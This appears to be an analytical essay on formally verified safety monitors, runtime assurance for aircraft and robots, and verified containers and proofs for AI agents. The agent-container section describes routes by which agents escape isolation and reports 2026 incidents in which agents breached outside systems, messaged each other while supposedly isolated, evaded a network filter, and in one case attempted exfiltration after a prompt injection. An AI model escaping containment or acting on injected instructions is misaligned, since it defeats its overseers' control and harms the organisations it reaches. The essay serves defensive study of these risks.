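The braking proof assumes real numbers and ideal brakes, but a vehicle runs machine code on 32- or 64-bit numbers. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of tools that carries a safety proof from a physical model to an executable monitor. The main example is a small robot that can change its speed almost instantly. In the model, the robot may drive at any speed up to V if the obstacle is at least εV away; otherwise it must stop.

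The tools work in four stages:

1. The user proves in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software with physical motion, that a robot obeying the rule never reaches the obstacle.
2. VeriPhy generates a monitor and a fallback from the model, with a proof that they keep any external controller within the rule.
3. It replaces each real number by an interval between two 32-bit integers. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown, and the monitor treats "unknown" as a reason to use the fallback. A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that the intervals always contain the true values.
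4. The verified compiler CakeML turns the result into machine code.

The KeYmaera X proofs are about 200,000 steps long. Bohrer and colleagues wrote a checker for them and proved in Isabelle/HOL that it accepts only valid proofs, provided the arithmetic facts in them are true. The checker took 6.5 seconds for the robot example.

The generated program also compares each new sensor reading with the model. If the distance to the obstacle has shrunk faster than the robot was moving, perhaps because the obstacle is moving towards the robot, the program raises an alarm. The robot can still try to stop, but the theorem no longer guarantees that this is safe.

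In the experiments, the robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 centimetres per second, with a control cycle of about 0.2 seconds. One controller was designed to jump to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres to spare. Bohrer and colleagues also report few false alarms.

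However, the final theorem assumes exact sensing. The robot's laser sensor could be wrong by 3 centimetres and detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. The experimenters allowed a margin of about 3 centimetres for the error, but a margin doesn't help when the sensor misses an obstacle. The theorem also assumes that the sensor and motor drivers are correct and that the untrusted controller cannot write to the monitor's memory. seL4's integrity theorem could justify the assumption about memory.

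VeriPhy has also generated monitors for a train controller and for motion controlled by acceleration, as in the braking example. WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists a 2019 follow-up that provides a "formal safety net" for ground robots that follow waypoints.

### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, which can take millions of attempts. A shield is a monitor that removes dangerous actions from the network's options. It can do this during and after training, so the network can learn without crashing.

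When the number of states is finite, a program can calculate the shield. It starts with every state that is not a crash, then repeatedly deletes each state from which every action could lead to a crash or to a deleted state. It stops when there is nothing left to delete, and the remaining states make up S.

Suppose a vehicle moves along a line of squares towards a wall. Each turn, it raises its speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it, then moves a number of squares equal to its new speed. At speed 2 with no free squares ahead, even braking moves it one square, into the wall, so the program deletes that state on its first pass. At speed 3 with two free squares, braking leads to the deleted state, so the program deletes this state too, on its second pass. At speed 3 with three free squares, the vehicle can stop in time (2 + 1 + 0 = 3), so the state stays. At speed 3 with seven free squares,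 the shield lets the network keep its speed or brake, but not accelerate.

The difficulty is the number of states. If the model of an aircraft has eight variables and the program divides each into 100 values, there are 10¹⁶ states. A shield may also keep a network trained behind it from learning to avoid danger by itself, so later removing the shield, or moving the network to a vehicle with a weaker one, would be a serious risk.

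After HACMS, DARPA took up the safety of learned controllers in its Assured Autonomy programme. One of its test cases was a neural network that used a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre line. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a later review of the field, lists taxiing with a neural network among the tasks for which runtime assurance has worked.

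### Recent flights

Singletary and colleagues avoid listing states in advance. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates what would happen if the fallback took over now, and calculates the smallest margin h by which the aircraft would stay within its limits. It then blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × (pilot's command) + λ × (fallback's command), where λ = e^(−βh).

When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the fallback, a level turn through 180 degrees, has full control. The constant β determines how early the change begins.

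In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 14 tests over five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and where the aircraft could fly. In one test, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet even though the pilot pushed against both limits. The team reports a 100% success rate, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. They attribute this to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands.

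This is good evidence that a monitor can restrain a fast aircraft without taking over completely, but weaker evidence that it can do so with a learned controller. The theorem holds for a network as well as for a pilot, as long as the model is accurate. But a network might give commands that no pilot would, and these could expose errors in the model that the tests missed.

There is less evidence from flights with a network in control. In July 2026, the US Air Force's research laboratory announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite (AFRL, 2026). The monitors ran in "shadow mode", so they recorded what they would have done but could not intervene. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the same flight. The network had to point a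 sensor at a target while keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun, and it turned the sensor away from the target when the Sun came too close.

One of the satellite's safety systems was a watchdog, a statistical model that predicts the network's performance from its internal activity. The predicted performance began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, and the sensor left its permitted range around the target at about 1,250 seconds. Almost six minutes of warning would be useful to an operator, but this was a single episode, and the watchdog was fitted to simulation data and has no proof of correctness. Hobbs and colleagues leave the performance of the guardrails, the monitors that enforce fixed limits, to a later paper.

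In some other recent tests, the fallback was a person. During flights in June 2026 reported in The Debrief's *AI-controlled F-16*, the pilot on board could turn off the autonomous system with a switch. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes more than 100 test points in which an AI system flew the X-62A to practise evading missiles. These flights show that learned controllers can fly fighter jets, but they did not test verified monitors.

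### Needless interventions and lost performance

A monitor has to allow for the worst case, so it will often intervene when nothing would have gone wrong. Suppose the vehicle in the braking example can slow at 8 m/s² on a dry road, but the designers assume 5 m/s² to allow for rain, and add 2 metres for sensor error. If the sensor's range is 20 metres, the monitor must keep the vehicle's steady speed low enough for it to always stop within that range. Setting A to 0 in the rule gives a limit of 12.9 m/s. If the designers had assumed a dry road and a perfect sensor, the limit would have been 17.1 m/s, so these precautions lower it by about a quarter.

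The F-16 tests showed a similar drawback. Guardrails began to intervene well above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the fallback. Giving the fallback more control near the limit would have reduced the bouncing, but the designers wanted the pilot to keep some authority there.

Researchers have tried to make monitors less intrusive. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish switching monitors, which replace the learned controller, from filtering monitors, which make the smallest change to its command that satisfies the limits. A filter can enforce several limits at once and usually interferes less, but it needs access to low-level commands such as thrust, and a vehicle's supplier may allow access only to waypoints. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another design, Neural Simplex, in which the fallback sends some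 information to the learned controller to reduce unnecessary switches.

### The monitor's own perception

An aircraft can usually measure its altitude without a neural network, but a car generally cannot detect pedestrians without one, so a monitor that must protect pedestrians may need a network of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat this as the central problem in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They doubt that anyone can currently give strong assurance for a learned component, meaning a justified claim that it fails on the order of once in a billion times. They therefore recommend trusting it as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, which they call guards.

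Whether this works depends mainly on where a guard gets its information:

| Source of the guard's information | Possible assurance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional sensors and software | Strong | Covers only hazards that these can detect |
| The learned controller's own perception system | None | An object missing for the controller is missing for the guard |
| Several different learned perception systems, combined | Weak | All of them may fail on the same difficult scene |

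A drone that must stay inside a geofence belongs in the first row, because ordinary navigation equipment can determine its position. A self-driving car belongs in the second row if its guard checks each planned move against the car's own list of detected objects. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "unassuredly guarded" even if the guard's code has a complete proof.

The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona illustrates the problem. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A verified monitor that relied on the same predictions would not have braked until it was too late.

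#### Independent sensors

One answer is to give the guard its own sensors and much simpler software. The guard can treat everything it detects as an unidentified object and keep a safe distance from it, so it does not need to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. Automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require in all new cars and light trucks by September 2029, works roughly like this in some cars.

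Bloomfield and Rushby object to relying on emergency braking for several reasons. Forward collisions are only one type of accident, and an American study sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at junctions. A simple guard may also brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system has correctly identified as harmless. To prevent this, the main system has to predict when the guard will brake and sometimes choose a worse route.

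If the guard also uses a learned perception system, the same scene may cause both systems to fail. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million if their failures were independent. But if a tenth of the scenes that cause one to fail also cause the other to fail, they would fail together once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that failures are independent, and little reason to expect it, because some scenes are simply hard to interpret.

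They still consider a learned guard useful as a middle layer, and compare this arrangement to the layered protection of a nuclear power station. The learned guard handles most problems smoothly, and a conventional emergency system handles the rest. The safety argument depends only on the emergency system, while the learned guard makes that system's abrupt interventions rare enough for people to accept. I find this the most convincing of their proposals, but its safety depends on how much the emergency system covers.

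#### Restricted conditions

Designers can also make the monitor's task easier by restricting where the vehicle operates. A shuttle bus on an isolated track may not need learned perception. Where this is too restrictive, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several specialised guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Forward-looking radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway needs cameras that look further ahead and a guard that adjusts the car's speed.

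Another component then has to recognise the current conditions and choose the right guard, and it needs strong assurance too. Bloomfield and Rushby think the task may be simple enough to do without a neural network, but they don't demonstrate this. Narrow conditions also make the vehicle less useful, since it must stop or hand over control whenever it leaves them.

### Tasks without a safe fallback

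A Simplex monitor is only useful if the vehicle has something safe to do when the learned controller fails. A slow robot in a corridor can stop. On a public road, stopping can itself cause harm. San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis interfered with emergency services. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. The F-16's level turn is a good fallback while there is clear airspace and fuel, but the aircraft still needs a way to land.

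A fallback that prevents one kind of failure can also cause another. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most vehicle monitors check for immediate dangers such as collisions, rather than whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. Even if each intervention is correct, a delivery drone that keeps backing away from obstacles may run too low on battery to reach a landing site. To prevent this, the designers would have to include the remaining energy and the distance to a landing site in the definition of S.

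For some tasks, S may be empty. An aircraft evading a missile may have no manoeuvre that is certain to work, so a monitor that required a guaranteed escape would reject every command, including the best one available. In all these cases, the designers can at least define what counts as an accident, but for a system that gives medical advice, they would first have to define which answers are harmful, and even refusing to answer could harm someone who needs help.

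## Verified containers and safety proofs for general AI systems

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a language model, reads the reply as a request to use a tool, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. It repeats this until the task is finished. The tools may run commands, edit files, browse the web or send email. A monitor like those in the previous section is hard to build for an agent, because few of its actions can be checked against anything as definite as a stopping distance.

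Researchers have proposed two other ways to use proof. The first is to run the AI system inside a verified container, so that it can reach only what its designers chose. Russell and colleagues called for research on such containers in 2015. The second is to prove that whatever the system does will have acceptable effects, which requires theorems about the outside world in addition to the theorems about computers that containers need.

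### The parts of a container

Servers usually separate programs using what are also called containers, but these provide fairly weak isolation. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that they share the host machine's kernel, so an agent can escape through a single kernel vulnerability. For agents that run code they have generated, it recommends either gVisor or Kata Containers, which are stronger. gVisor handles the agent's system calls in a user-mode program, which leaves less of the real kernel exposed. Kata Containers gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Both reduce the code an agent can attack, but neither has a proof like seL4's.

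Suppose a company uses an agent to repair bugs in its software. The agent's commands run in a virtual machine, and the language model runs on graphics processors. A fully verified container would need at least these theorems:

| Part | What a theorem would have to show | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor, the program that creates and separates virtual machines | The agent cannot read or change anything in other virtual machines | Proofs exist for seL4 on 64-bit Arm and for part of Amazon's hypervisor |
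| Network gateway | Only approved connections leave the virtual machine | In use and tested, without a comparable proof |
| Tool permissions | Every request to a tool follows the rules for the current task | Research designs and proposals |
| Accelerator drivers and firmware | A graphics processor cannot reach memory that belongs to someone else | Outside the proofs of both hypervisors |

Gateways are the most developed of the unverified parts. Red Hat (2026) describes one in a system called OpenShell that blocks every outgoing connection not on a list. For a coding agent with its own model server, the list might have a single entry. In Red Hat's test, a prompt injection (text, for example on a web page, that a model treats as if it were instructions from its user) caused an agent to try to send secrets to an outside machine, and the gateway blocked the connection. The test is encouraging,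 but it comes from the vendor, and a list with one entry is an easy case. The bug-repairing agent would also need to reach the company's code and perhaps sites that host software libraries.

Tool permissions are harder because the right permissions depend on the task. CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a sandbox that uses capabilities to limit the damage from prompt injection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) says that CaMeL assumes the user's own request is trustworthy, ignores side channels such as timing, and loses some performance because it uses two language models. The paper suggests adding a formally verified intermediate language so that software could check some properties of the agent's plan before the plan is carried out.

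*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes capabilities that also specify the purpose of an action. Where an ordinary capability might let an agent send email, one with a specified purpose might let it send email only to answer a particular customer about a particular order. *AgenticOS* cites seL4 as evidence that developers can prove kernel-level isolation, but seL4's proofs did not have to address questions of meaning, such as whether an email is about a particular order.

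Nobody appears to have published a working agent sandbox built on seL4. One is possible in principle, since seL4 can already run Linux in a virtual machine, as it did for the drone software RapidEdge. But AI servers use many processor cores and fast devices with direct memory access, and seL4's proofs cover neither.

### Amazon's verified isolation layer

The closest system in commercial use is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in December 2025 and made generally available in June 2026 on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors. InfoQ (2026), citing The New Stack, reported that these were the first servers in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation between virtual machines.

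*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes an engine that sits beneath the rest of Amazon's hypervisor and controls a second set of page tables. The processor uses these to translate the addresses produced by a virtual machine's own page tables, so a virtual machine cannot reach another customer's memory even if an attacker controls its operating system. The rest of the hypervisor cannot access customers' data directly either and must go through a small set of calls to the engine. A bug in the rest of the hypervisor should therefore do less damage than it would in a conventional hypervisor.

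The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust, a memory-safe language, and proved in Isabelle/HOL that it meets its specification. They also proved integrity and a form of noninterference that allows listed exceptions. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 when Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference. The team used two other tools to prove that the engine's locks, which coordinate processor cores that share data, are correct.

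Mulligan wrote that the functional correctness proof covered all operations, but later descriptions are narrower. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, limits it to the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues also include power management, some utility calls and part of memory-fault handling, and list PCI device management as future work. Graphics processors usually connect to a server as PCI devices, so an agent with its own accelerator would depend on code that the proofs do not yet cover.

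Amazon has verified much of the Nitro component that separates customers, so Saidi's description of Nitro as "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor" is too broad. The proofs depend on the Rust compiler and the hardware being correct, whereas seL4's proofs extend to machine code on some processors. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Until they do, customers have to take Amazon's word for what has been proved.

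Even a complete proof would not show that the engine can contain an agent, because Amazon designed it to protect customers from each other and from Amazon's own staff. If the bug-repairing agent runs on such a server, it should be unable to read another company's memory, but it can still use every network connection and password its own company has given it.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems that they were not supposed to touch. An agent can get out in three general ways, and a verified kernel or hypervisor helps with only some of them:

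| Cause | What verification does |
|---|---|
| A flaw in the isolation software | Prevents it, if the flaw would have been in the part that the proof covers |
| A wrong configuration | Ensures that the system enforces the configuration, including the mistake |
| A permitted channel | Nothing, because the agent is using access that the policy grants |

Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A proof about system initialisation, like seL4's on 32-bit Arm, would have shown that the agents' access matched a written description. But if that description allowed an internet connection, the kernel would have provided one.

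METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July. If all the agents had permission to read from and write to a shared service, the messages would not have violated a noninterference theorem. According to Press Trust of India, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter in September and queried an outside chatbot. A network filter is normally separate from the kernel, so it would have needed its own specification and proof.

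Three incidents are too few to show how common each cause is, but they suggest that replacing only the kernel would leave several ways to escape.

### Why useful permissions are outside the theorem

The bug-repairing agent cannot repair bugs without permission to change the company's code. Once it has that permission, a correct repair and a back door are both permitted changes under seL4's integrity theorem. Telling them apart would require a specification of what the code should do, and writing one is a separate and much larger task than specifying who may change the code.

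Confidentiality has the same limit. An agent that answers customers' email must read the inbox and send messages out, so the policy allows information to flow from the inbox to the agent and from the agent to the outside world. Noninterference does not restrict which information the agent passes on. The designer could put a checking program between the agent and the network, as with the drone's encrypted radio link, but that program would have to recognise a secret in ordinary language, even if the agent had reworded it.

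Designers can narrow permissions with rules about particular actions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives examples for agents that manage servers. An agent may not delete a running service or reduce its number of copies to zero, and must instead propose a deletion for review. Engineers could plausibly prove that a program enforces these rules. But an agent that reduced a busy service from 50 copies to one would break neither rule, and one copy might serve customers little better than none.

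Anjana Rajan makes a similar point about verified software in general in the abstract of her seL4 Summit keynote (2026), writing that local correctness "does not translate to system reliability". Verified isolation is still useful for an agent because it limits how far a mistake or an attack can spread. Whether the agent uses its remaining permissions well depends on what happens after the permitted action, which the second proposal addresses.

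### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control over an AI that is more capable than people. Their argument has roughly six premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI, or someone using one, may find and exploit any flaw that exists.
2. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.
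3. If a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it.
4. Other evidence of safety is unreliable, because an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs.
5. AI will soon be able to write useful programs together with proofs that they are safe.
6. Hardware can refuse to run a program, or to take a physical action, without a valid proof.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" concludes that people should deploy powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The recipient checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and one proof checker has only 300 lines of Python. An untrustworthy AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as people kept control of the checker.

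In one example, terrorists want to use AI to make and release a virus. The design software, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that would spread the virus would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the attackers would have to get past every check.

The third premise relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorem, the one that came up in the 2015 agenda. Let T be a set of axioms that describes a system and φ a safety property. By the completeness theorem, if φ is true in every model of T, meaning every situation that fits the axioms, then φ has a proof from T. So if φ has no proof, some situation fits T but violates φ. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have only finitely many states, and infer that a real violation must exist.

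This is reasonable for a program with an exact description, but the theorem doesn't limit the proof's length. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so the proof that a system is safe might be too long to find or store.

The inference is much weaker for physical systems because T is then only an approximation. Suppose an electronic lock is modeled with the axiom that the door opens only when someone enters the right code. This implies that nobody can open the door without the code, but a burglar could still force it with a crowbar, which the axiom doesn't account for. The second premise is also affected, since "provably impossible" means impossible according to T. In practice, timing attacks on seL4 can leak secrets even though the theorem holds.

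The fifth premise is bolder than a prediction that AI will write proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would use mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks compute their results) to work out which algorithm a network has learned, then rewrite it as ordinary code. They argue that networks learn better than other programs but have no special advantage once trained. Even if this is right, rewriting a network does not supply the missing specification. If the network fails to detect power lines, an exact translation of it will fail to detect them too.

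As for the sixth premise, Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list provably compliant hardware, reliable sensors and proofs that a device will detect tampering among the problems researchers still have to solve. Even their "quite easy" specification, that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, would not stop someone with a stolen password. But it would rule out many other attacks, and it does not require a theory of human values.

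The claim that this is the only path depends mostly on the fourth premise. Tegmark and Omohundro say that supporters of other approaches should explain how they guarantee success. That is fair, but it only shows that the alternatives lack a guarantee, and the proposal itself has one only if its axioms about the physical world are true.

### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell were also among the 17 researchers who wrote a more detailed and more cautious version. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components:

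- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** provides evidence, such as a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance of safety. Ideally, society would choose this limit through public deliberation.

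A world model is necessary because most of what people care about is outcomes. For example, engineers could use ordinary methods to prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens, because that rule covers only the machine's inputs and outputs. But the rule would not stop the machine from making a new pathogen. A rule against making any sequence that could cause an epidemic would, but proving that the machine follows it requires a model of how a sequence leads to disease.

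Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions hidden in the training data (level 0) | Causal models that human experts have fully checked (level 3) | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world (level 5) |
| Safety specification | Human judges assess the system (level 1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (level 3) | A complete description of what people want in all contexts (level 7) |
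| Verifier | Improvised tests (level 1) | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever (level 6) | A sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check (level 10) |

The rules for the aircraft network ACAS Xu would be level 3 specifications. A specification that uses one network to define a stop sign for another is at best level 4, which allows learned components to stand for concepts that people can't define. The levels measure ambition rather than feasibility, so a higher level is not always the better choice.

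The framework requires a verifier to approve the AI's output before it has any effect, whichever channel it uses, whereas a container limits the channels through which the AI can act. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong and keep a trustworthy backup ready, much like the Simplex designs for vehicles. Developers could approve a system for a limited time only, which would make the proof easier because the world model wouldn't have to predict as far ahead.

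Their examples vary widely in difficulty. One is to translate a program from C to Rust and prove the two versions equivalent. Its world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Another example is a system that gives medical advice, with a model of the human body, and a third is a system that would stabilise the climate.

### What Safeguarded AI now funds

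ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's director Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, set out a revised thesis in May 2026:

| | First thesis (early 2024) | Second thesis (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that advanced AI can be useful in critical work under mathematical guarantees, and build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers" | Use AI to make formal modelling and verification much faster and more widely applicable, and so make society more resilient |
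| Machine learning | A separate part of the programme, with £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Business and safety-critical uses | Cybersecurity first, including projects with no physical component |

Ammann says the programme changed because AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. Neither reason shows that the original method fails, so the change doesn't prove critics right. But the programme has given up on creating a world in which every powerful AI has to pass through a verifier, which was the part of the plan that dealt most directly with dangerous AI.

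The tools part of the programme is fully funded and has four strands. One is developing a mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. Another is building a database for AI agents that can reject entries that lack a valid proof. A third is designing ways for people to inspect the specifications and assumptions, because everything else depends on them once machines write the proofs. The last studies social questions, such as whose preferences a specification should reflect and how a regulator can know that a proof applies to the system in use.

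The applications part still had money to allocate in May 2026, and the whole programme ends in late 2027. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified components can withstand sustained attack, and regards the cost of proof as the main obstacle that AI could remove. The programme's open questions include whether the AI agents that do this work will remain steerable through 2030. A small proof checker can reject a false proof from such an agent, but it cannot detect a subtle error in a specification the agent wrote.

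### Objections and replies

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson objects that nobody has an adequate model of the world, nobody can prove claims about physical things, and nobody has specified harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss versions of all three objections.

The world may be too complicated to model accurately enough, especially where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the plan has 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. Raising it to 99.9% for the same plan requires an ε of about one in a million. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, and no proof can do that for situations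 that have never occurred.

The model can also allow for a set of possible human behaviours, and the verifier must then prove safety for each one. This avoids having to predict which one will occur. However, if the set includes everything a person might do with a piece of advice, almost no useful advice will pass verification.

If an AI can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, the world must be predictable enough for the plan to work, which suggests that an accurate model is possible. But the AI only needs a model of one plan that works, while the verifier needs a model of every way harm could arise. The AI's model may also be encoded in a network that nobody can interpret. And some harm, such as bad medical advice, doesn't require a plan at all.

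Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models to vague confidence, but it doesn't justify calling the result guaranteed.

A mathematical proof cannot show that a particular chip, sensor or brake matches its description. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that researchers can treat a physical system as an approximate computation and put limits on the error. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deriving models from well-tested laws of physics and building systems up from simple, verified hardware. They accept that attackers have defeated verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

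Tegmark and Omohundro also draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Nobody can prove that a bridge will stand, so engineers measured the strength of steel, added margins and inspected the results. The comparison supports using mathematical models to calculate risk, but it doesn't show that they can provide certainty. Bridges also don't face an opponent who searches for the one load that the engineers forgot, which is the situation in their first premise.

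Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that an AI may exploit the difference between harm and any simpler measure used in its place. They reply, in part, that other approaches also need a formal statement of the goal. This is only partly convincing, because a developer who trains a model on people's ratings does not claim to have proved it safe. They also hope that AI will suggest and criticise specifications and find cases in which two of them conflict. This could expose many mistakes, though people would still have to decide which specification is right.

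The best reply from proponents of safety proofs is to start with properties that people can already state. A DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens, or AI hardware that works only in a permitted place, would be useful even without a definition of harm. However, each of these properties addresses only one route to harm.

The world model is the most important of the disputed premises. Both sides can accept that a valid proof holds whenever its assumptions do, and better AI may well make proofs easy to produce. People can often avoid defining harm by choosing a narrower property, such as that no sequence from a DNA synthesis machine causes an epidemic. But proving even that property requires a model that is right about sequences nobody has studied, because a capable adversary would choose those.

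In the new ARIA thesis, Ammann writes that for scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and climate, the target of verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about the disease. Engineers who verify a kernel have an advantage because they can often change the machine when it doesn't match the model.

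## The cost of proof and the effect of AI on it

The proof that seL4's C code matches its specification took between 11 and 25 person-years, depending on what one counts. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives the larger figure for the whole project, including exploratory work and models the team ended up not using. About 12 of those years went into the kernel's own proof, and most of the rest into tools and libraries that later projects can reuse.

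Other researchers usually quote 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In a blog post, *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser objects that both numbers include too much. He attributes 11 of the person-years to the kernel and says people wrote 165,000 of the lines, while tools generated the rest. The kernel has 8,500 lines of C, so that is about 19 lines of handwritten proof per line of code.

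Estimates of cost per line also differ in what they include. The table combines Klein's figures with those in Heiser's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016):

| Software | Cost per line | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | About $700 | Verification only, with all 25 person-years |
| seL4 | Under $350 | Verification only, with the 12 person-years spent on the kernel |
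| seL4 | Under $400 | Design, programming and verification, without reusable tools and libraries |
| High-assurance microkernel from the company Green Hills | About $1,000 | Everything from design to certification |
| Pistachio, an earlier university microkernel | Two to three times less than seL4's $400 | Design and programming, with no assurance and no later bug-fixing |

Klein also cites a cost of $1,000 per line for an evaluation at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security. The scheme's high levels require proofs about a system's design, but evaluators use testing and inspection to connect the design to the code. Klein admits that the comparison with seL4 isn't entirely fair, because verification is only one part of certification and the Common Criteria mostly concern security rather than full correctness. Heiser's claim that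 verified software is "already much cheaper" than traditional high-assurance software is therefore a little too strong. The figures suggest that proof costs no more than the best conventional methods, and two to three times as much as careful programming without assurance.

A proof reduces a manufacturer's certification costs only if regulators accept it in place of other evidence. In a talk abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit, June Andronick of Proofcraft describes a draft European standard for operating systems that did not mention formal verification. Under that draft, the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to provide weaker evidence, for example by checking the source code for memory errors with an analysis tool. The editors have since accepted her additions on functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but the standard is not yet final.

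### Size and change

Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's size comes from a 2015 study by Matichuk and colleagues, who compared the sizes of statements and their proofs. Invariants help explain the rule. If a kernel has 100 operations and each must preserve 150 invariants, there are 15,000 facts to prove. Doubling the number of both operations and invariants quadruples that to 60,000.

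Changes take a lot of work for the same reason. Adding one operation to this kernel requires 150 proofs, and adding one invariant requires a proof for every existing operation, including unchanged ones. seL4's proofs have grown to well over a million lines, according to Heiser, and the developers must keep them all valid as the kernel changes.

Two projects presented at the seL4 Summit show why extending seL4 and its proofs can be difficult. Proofcraft needed new proof techniques to extend the security proofs to 64-bit Arm, because the contents of virtual processors and floating-point units, unlike objects in memory, can stay in the processor's registers when the kernel switches programs. At UNSW, the work on time protection kept breaking seL4's existing correctness proofs until the researchers changed their approach.

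Software that runs on top of the kernel may take less effort to verify, because developers can divide it into small parts. Heiser gives the example of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. Its driver for one Ethernet device has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. seL4 isolates the components from each other, so each can be verified separately. Early experiments suggest that automatic tools can do much of this verification.

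A suitable programming language can also reduce the effort of proof. Cogent, from Heiser's group, generates C code together with a proof that the C matches a more abstract description. Heiser reports 0.6 person-years per thousand lines for two functions of a file system written in Cogent, compared with 1.4 for seL4. However, the two functions totalled only about 500 lines, and if effort grows with the square of size, small programs should take less effort per line in any language.

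### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Researchers often compare verified systems by dividing lines of proof by lines of code. Heiser calls this ratio meaningless because it ignores how much the proof establishes. For example, proving a sorting function fully correct takes a longer proof than proving only that its output is in order, so the stronger result has a worse ratio even though the code is the same.

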